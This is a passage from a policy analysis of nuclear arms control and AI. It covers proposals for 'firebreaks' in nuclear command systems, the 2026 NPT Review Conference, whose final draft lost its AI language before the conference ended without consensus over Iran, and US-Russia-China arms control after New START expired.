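A government can carry out such a review alone, whatever its relations with its rivals. It would benefit from finding its own faults even if no other government did the same. But the review would build little confidence abroad unless the government told others that it had done the review and how.

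Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, suggests in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the major nuclear powers hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Because firebreaks would not stop a leader from acting on bad advice from an AI system, Kimball would combine them with a move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time. The Arms Control Association has also proposed that the P5 negotiate a binding declaration on human control, along with best practices for reducing the risks of AI in military systems.

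Many of these ideas are rules of conduct that nobody could fully verify, and US experts at Montreux reported doubts in Washington about that approach. The war in Ukraine and North Korea's behaviour had made Americans wary of "putting too many eggs in the norms basket" when adversaries routinely break norms. The experts saw this as a particular problem for emerging technologies, where discussions are more about norms than verifiable limits. They still considered the norm against using nuclear weapons indispensable. Their objection applies most to a promise not to interfere with command systems, which is worth little if the rival cheats, and least to fail-safe reviews.

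### The 2026 NPT conference

The review conference that opened in New York in April 2026 gave states a chance to put some of this into an agreed text. A week in, Baklitskiy gave his impressions, based on what he was hearing from New York, to Alexandra Zubenko of the PIR Center in an interview published on 4 May as *Fatigue Without a Breakthrough* (Zubenko, 2026). He described a certain fatigue. In 2022 delegations had been determined to adopt a final document at all costs, but after two failures in a row the urgency seemed to have diminished. Russia, the United States and China also appeared less engaged than in 2022.

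Baklitskiy thought this might not be entirely bad, since some of the procedural fights people had feared had not happened. He named Iran as a potentially significant problem and pointed out that almost any state could block a document that needed consensus. He did not mention AI.

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the failure largely to a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

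Negotiators had removed the strongest language on AI before the Review Conference failed to reach consensus, though AI did not cause the failure. The first draft mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and reducing the risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft contained neither. It had more than the first on confidence-building, crisis communications, military contacts and discussion of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. Governments thus found the familiar tools discussed at Montreux easier to accept than a rule about AI.

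InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. This disappointed the hope expressed in *Messages from Moscow* that Russia's own statement on human involvement might lead to common wording. Moscow was willing to describe its practice in a national report but apparently not to let the conference make it a shared commitment. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five nuclear powers also worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

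The draft would also have set up structured, in-person discussions of the nuclear powers' national reports at the next conference, in 2031. Other governments could have used them to ask Russia, for example, what it means by human involvement in nuclear decisions. At the last moment the United States tried to save the section on improving the review process by making it a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked the attempt, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Baklitskiy had told Zubenko that he doubted there would be a standalone document, because the review process usually balances different interests within a single text. China's delegate made a similar objection, saying that nobody should pick one part out of a package.

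### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Experts at Montreux had said that both countries should make it a priority to keep to its limits at least until then. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, but the United States ignored the offer, according to *One Year In* (2026), a review of Donald Trump's nuclear record. The offer was worth less than the treaty had been, because Moscow had long refused to carry out the treaty's verification measures.

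In its report to the NPT conference, Russia listed some older measures that it will continue, including notifications, communication lines and a policy of not targeting other states. Washington and Moscow could most easily use these channels to discuss a false alarm or a malfunctioning drone, since they would not have to negotiate anything new.

The Trump administration wants multilateral talks that include China. The P5 met in Casablanca in April, but the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) found no sign of progress and called a joint statement unlikely. At the NPT conference, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, called the American proposal an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal onto others, and said China had "no interest" in it. On 21 May, France, the United Kingdom and the United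 States nevertheless urged all five to begin talks on strategic stability, transparency and concrete steps to reduce risk. Russia and China want Washington to accept Moscow's offer on the New START limits and explore a successor treaty.
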